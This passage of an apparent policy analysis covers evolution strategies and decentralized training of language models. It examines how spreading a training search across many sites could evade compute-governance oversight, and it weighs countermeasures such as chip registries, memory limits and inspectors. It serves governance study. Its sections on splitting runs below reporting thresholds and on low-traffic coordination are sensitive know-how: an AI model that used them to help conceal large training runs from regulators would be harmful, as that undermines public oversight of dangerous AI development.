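Suppose the network has a single weight, currently 0.50, and σ is 0.1. One worker tries 0.60 and scores 9, while another tries 0.40 and scores 5. Their changes are +1 and −1 in units of σ, so the sum is 9 − 5 = 4. Dividing by nσ, or 0.2, gives 20, which is the slope of the score between the two points. If α is 0.001, the weight rises to 0.52. Each worker can do this calculation itself, so they all end up with the same weights without sending them to each other.

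A score takes up about four bytes, so even a million candidates would produce only about 4 MB of scores per generation. The gradient of the 70-billion-weight model takes up about 140 GB.

Salimans and colleagues used evolution strategies with 1,440 parallel workers to train a simulated humanoid to walk, and the training took under ten minutes. On most Atari games, their method matched A3C, a standard reinforcement-learning method of the time, but needed three to ten times as much game data. The workers only run the network and never calculate gradients, which cut the computation for a given amount of data by a factor of about three and helped offset the extra data. With roughly the same total compute, evolution strategies did better than A3C on 23 games and worse on 28.

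The main doubt concerned large networks. When a random change alters every weight at once, the score gives little information about any one of them. Salimans and colleagues cited theoretical work in which the number of steps needed grows in proportion to the number of weights. They replied that the number of steps depends on how hard the task is, and that adding weights doesn't necessarily make the task harder. For years nobody could settle this for language models, because researchers had only used the method on networks with up to a few million weights.

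### Evolution strategies for language models

Two groups reported results on models with billions of weights in 2025. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned seven language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights on Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. They used a population of only 30, whereas Salimans and colleagues had used far larger populations for much smaller networks.

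Evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 18 for PPO and 21 for GRPO, two common reinforcement-learning methods. All the methods used the same number of scored answers, but in most cases evolution strategies matched the other two with less than a fifth of them. Evolution strategies raised the smallest model's accuracy from 0.1% to 14.4%, while neither of the other methods raised it above 0.5%.

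*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduces EGGROLL, a method that makes very large populations practical. Normally each candidate needs its own random number for every weight, and moving these numbers through a chip's memory takes longer than the arithmetic. EGGROLL builds each candidate's changes from two much smaller sets of numbers. For a table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, the simplest version needs 16,384 random numbers instead of 67 million. The chip can also process the unchanged weights for many candidates together. This made training about 100 times faster for billion-weight models with large populations.

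Fine-tuning with EGGROLL compared well with gradient methods. On Countdown, a model with 1.5 billion weights reached 35% accuracy, compared with 23% using GRPO on the same hardware for the same time. Sarkar and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights on 32 chips for 12 hours, which raised its score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 13% to 30%. GRPO would not fit in memory for that model because its gradient-based optimizer stores extra numbers for each weight.

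Training a language model from scratch was much less efficient. Sarkar and colleagues trained a tiny model with populations of up to 1,048,576. Small populations did much worse than the largest, which predicted text better than a comparable network trained with a basic gradient method on the same amount of data. However, the largest population took about 180 times as many chip-hours as the gradient method. This ratio is only a rough guide because the two networks had different designs and used different kinds of arithmetic.

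If the same penalty applied to the population case, training every candidate with evolution strategies would take 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP. The search would need about 5.8 million H100s for 90 days, more than a quarter of all the AI computing capacity sold by the end of 2025. An operator who used evolution strategies to save on communication would therefore need far more hardware, which would make the search much easier to notice. Later work may reduce the penalty. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) describes a version that scores each random change once instead of twice, but even if this halved the penalty from a factor of 180 to 90, it would still be large.

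Pretraining probably explains the contrast between fine-tuning and training from scratch. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a population of 30 may be enough for fine-tuning because useful changes to a language model lie along relatively few directions. A network with random weights lacks this advantage. The evidence for search that needs little compute and communication therefore applies mostly to improving models that somebody else has already trained.

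An outer loop can also use evolution strategies to adjust a learning rule, as some researchers have done on a small scale. Each candidate is a slightly different rule. The workers still exchange only scores, and the network that each rule trains can learn from gradients as usual, so the 180-fold penalty need not apply.

### Gradient training over slow connections

Gradient training needs less communication than it used to. In DiLoCo, each site trains a full copy of the model alone for many steps. The sites then average the changes to their weights and resume training from the same updated weights. Later versions also compress the data they send. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, report that such methods often cut communication by a factor of up to 500.

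The largest published run of this kind whose compute outsiders can calculate produced Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion weights. Contributors trained it over the internet on 1.1 trillion tokens, which takes about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight per token. That is about a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4 and half the ceiling in MIRI's proposed treaty. Each contributor needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Contributors trained separately for 30 steps at a time, then sent only the largest 1.6% of the changes to the weights, compressed to about 2 GB.

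| Method | What a site sends | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient training, 70 billion weights | 140 GB | every step |
| Covenant-72B, 72 billion weights | about 2 GB | every 30 steps |
| Population case with inherited weights | a score, and 20 GB for each winner | once per generation |
| Evolution strategies, any size | about 4 bytes per candidate | once per generation |

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens in an ordinary data center. Covenant-72B did slightly worse on some other tests. Lidin and colleagues note that the two models differed in data and training recipe. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so matching it shows that the method works but doesn't put Covenant-72B close to the frontier.

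No newer run has clearly used more compute. *Agora* (2026), from the company Pluralis Research, describes a model with 8.6 billion weights that 330 contributor machines trained in 40 days, mostly on consumer graphics cards. Training a model of that size on 500 billion tokens implies about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly an eighteenth of Covenant-72B's total. Unlike DiLoCo, the system splits the model among machines, so no single machine has to hold all of it. It was 63% as efficient as training on H100s in one place.

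0G Labs (2026) claims in a press release that it had already trained a larger model, with 107 billion weights, in July 2025. The company doesn't give the number of training tokens, so we can't estimate the run's compute from the model's size. It stands to gain from claiming the record, and it says it is now retraining the model in public.

Large companies can also spread ordinary training over several sites if they have fast connections between them. NVIDIA reports training a model with 340 billion weights in two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart, at over 96% of the speed it achieved in a single data center. OpenAI and Google have used more than one data center to train frontier models, according to Kryś and colleagues. These companies split their training because no single site can supply enough electricity, and each site is still large.

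### What spreading a search does to oversight

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training from decentralized training, which policy discussions often confuse. In distributed training, one organization coordinates several sites, so a government has somebody to question or fine. In decentralized training, a community contributes the chips and nobody is in charge. They found no project that had become fully decentralized by 2025, though some developers were aiming for it.

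Decentralized training and multi-site population searches both make large runs harder to detect and let an operator divide a run into pieces that each fall below a reporting threshold. Decentralized training also has what some in the field call the "no off-switch" problem, because closing one site doesn't stop the rest. A population search is equally resilient, even when a single operator runs it. If a site closes, the search loses a few candidates, and in evolution strategies every worker holds a complete copy of the current weights.

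Ansari calls distributed training the strongest skeptical argument against compute governance. He thinks that if it keeps growing, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier training runs physically. MIRI's Barnett lists distributed training among the main ways to train a catastrophically dangerous model on small, unmonitored clusters, and considers the problem difficult to reverse once it arises. Rahman (2026) finds in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that spreading hardware over many sites could weaken rules that apply only to clusters above a certain size.

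These assessments are mainly about gradient training. They apply more strongly to population-based search, because independent candidates lose little efficiency when they train in different places. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the data traffic of a distributed run, though he thinks a competent adversary might evade this. Searches that exchange mostly scores would produce much less traffic for providers to detect.

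### Checks that do not need one large building

Spreading a search out doesn't reduce the compute it needs. Kryś and colleagues stress this and conclude that export controls on chips will remain relevant. The population case takes 32,000 H100s for 90 days whether they are in one building or many. The total usually rises when sites have to cooperate on a single model. At Agora's 63% efficiency, the same training would take about 51,000 chips. The from-scratch case needs far more chips than exist, so no arrangement of sites would make it possible today. The model-driven case already fits on one server.

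A chip registry would record who owns each AI chip and where it is, so officials could notice an owner with 32,000 chips even if no site held more than a few. Barnett proposes building location checks into new chips, which would work only if the chips could securely confirm their location. He also suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers, who could rent from large data centers instead, and requiring companies to report their stockpiles. A registry would work best for chips not yet sold, and it would miss smuggled ones.

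A registry would probably also miss consumer graphics cards like those that trained Agora's model, and extending it to them would affect millions of people who play video games. However, consumer hardware is a poor basis for a large secret project. At the rate Agora's contributors achieved, finishing the population case in 90 days would take about 570,000 machines. Folding@home, a volunteer computing project that simulates proteins, had about 280,000 graphics cards at its peak, but it got them by appealing to the public. Kryś and colleagues warn that Folding@home's raw computing speed would not carry over directly to AI training.

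Another reply to the skeptics is that every site needs enough memory to hold a whole candidate, unless the operator splits each candidate among sites. Rahman proposes that rules cover clusters with a lot of memory as well as those with a lot of computing speed. Anyone who stayed below both limits would have to train smaller models or use many more machines, which would raise the cost. Fast memory already accounts for nearly half the price of some advanced AI chips.

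A memory limit would be less effective against population-based search than against the training of one large model. It restricts the size of each candidate but not the number of candidates, much as a per-model compute threshold does. Evolution strategies also need less memory than gradient training, because they run the network without computing gradients. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, but Barnett points out that this would make tracking harder and more intrusive.

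Other checks rely on people. Barnett recommends legal protection for employees who report dangerous work, interviews with staff, and possibly inspectors stationed permanently at AI companies, like those the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at power plants. Like an embedded evaluator, such an inspector could find a search no matter how many buildings it occupied. An employee could reveal a search that no inspector knew about. Spreading a search over many sites may make it more likely to be reported, since more technicians and landlords come into contact with it, although most of them would see only a few ordinary servers.

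Inspectors can visit only the organizations they know about, and a small team has few potential whistleblowers. But a small team running the population case would still have to obtain about $140 million worth of computing, and its investors, suppliers and cloud companies would all know something about the project. If the sites are in different countries, these checks also require those countries to cooperate. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He doubts that leaders would accept the equivalent for AI today.

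### Whether anyone has done it

Nobody has published a large population-based search that ran across many sites. The biggest experiment Sarkar and colleagues describe used 128 chips for at most a day, about 1/22,000 of the chip-hours in the population case. They don't report dividing it among sites. Qiu and colleagues mention data centers only as a future way to speed up exploration. Covenant-72B and Agora used many sites, but each trained a single model.

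This absence is only weak evidence that such a search would be difficult. Companies with 32,000 chips to spare already have them in fast clusters, where a search is easier to manage, and current law gives them little reason to spread it across sites. Groups that work with scattered hardware have had far too little of it. All the training of Covenant-72B took about 1/200 of the compute in the population case. A search could also have gone unreported, because an operator who wanted to avoid attention wouldn't publish it.

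Researchers have separately tested the parts needed for a search spread across many sites. Salimans and colleagues coordinated more than a thousand workers by exchanging scores, and Covenant-72B's contributors used ordinary internet connections to train a network several times larger than any candidate in the population case. Combining these methods would take engineering work, but there is no obvious technical barrier. It is still unknown whether the combined search would find anything important, even if it ran at a single site.
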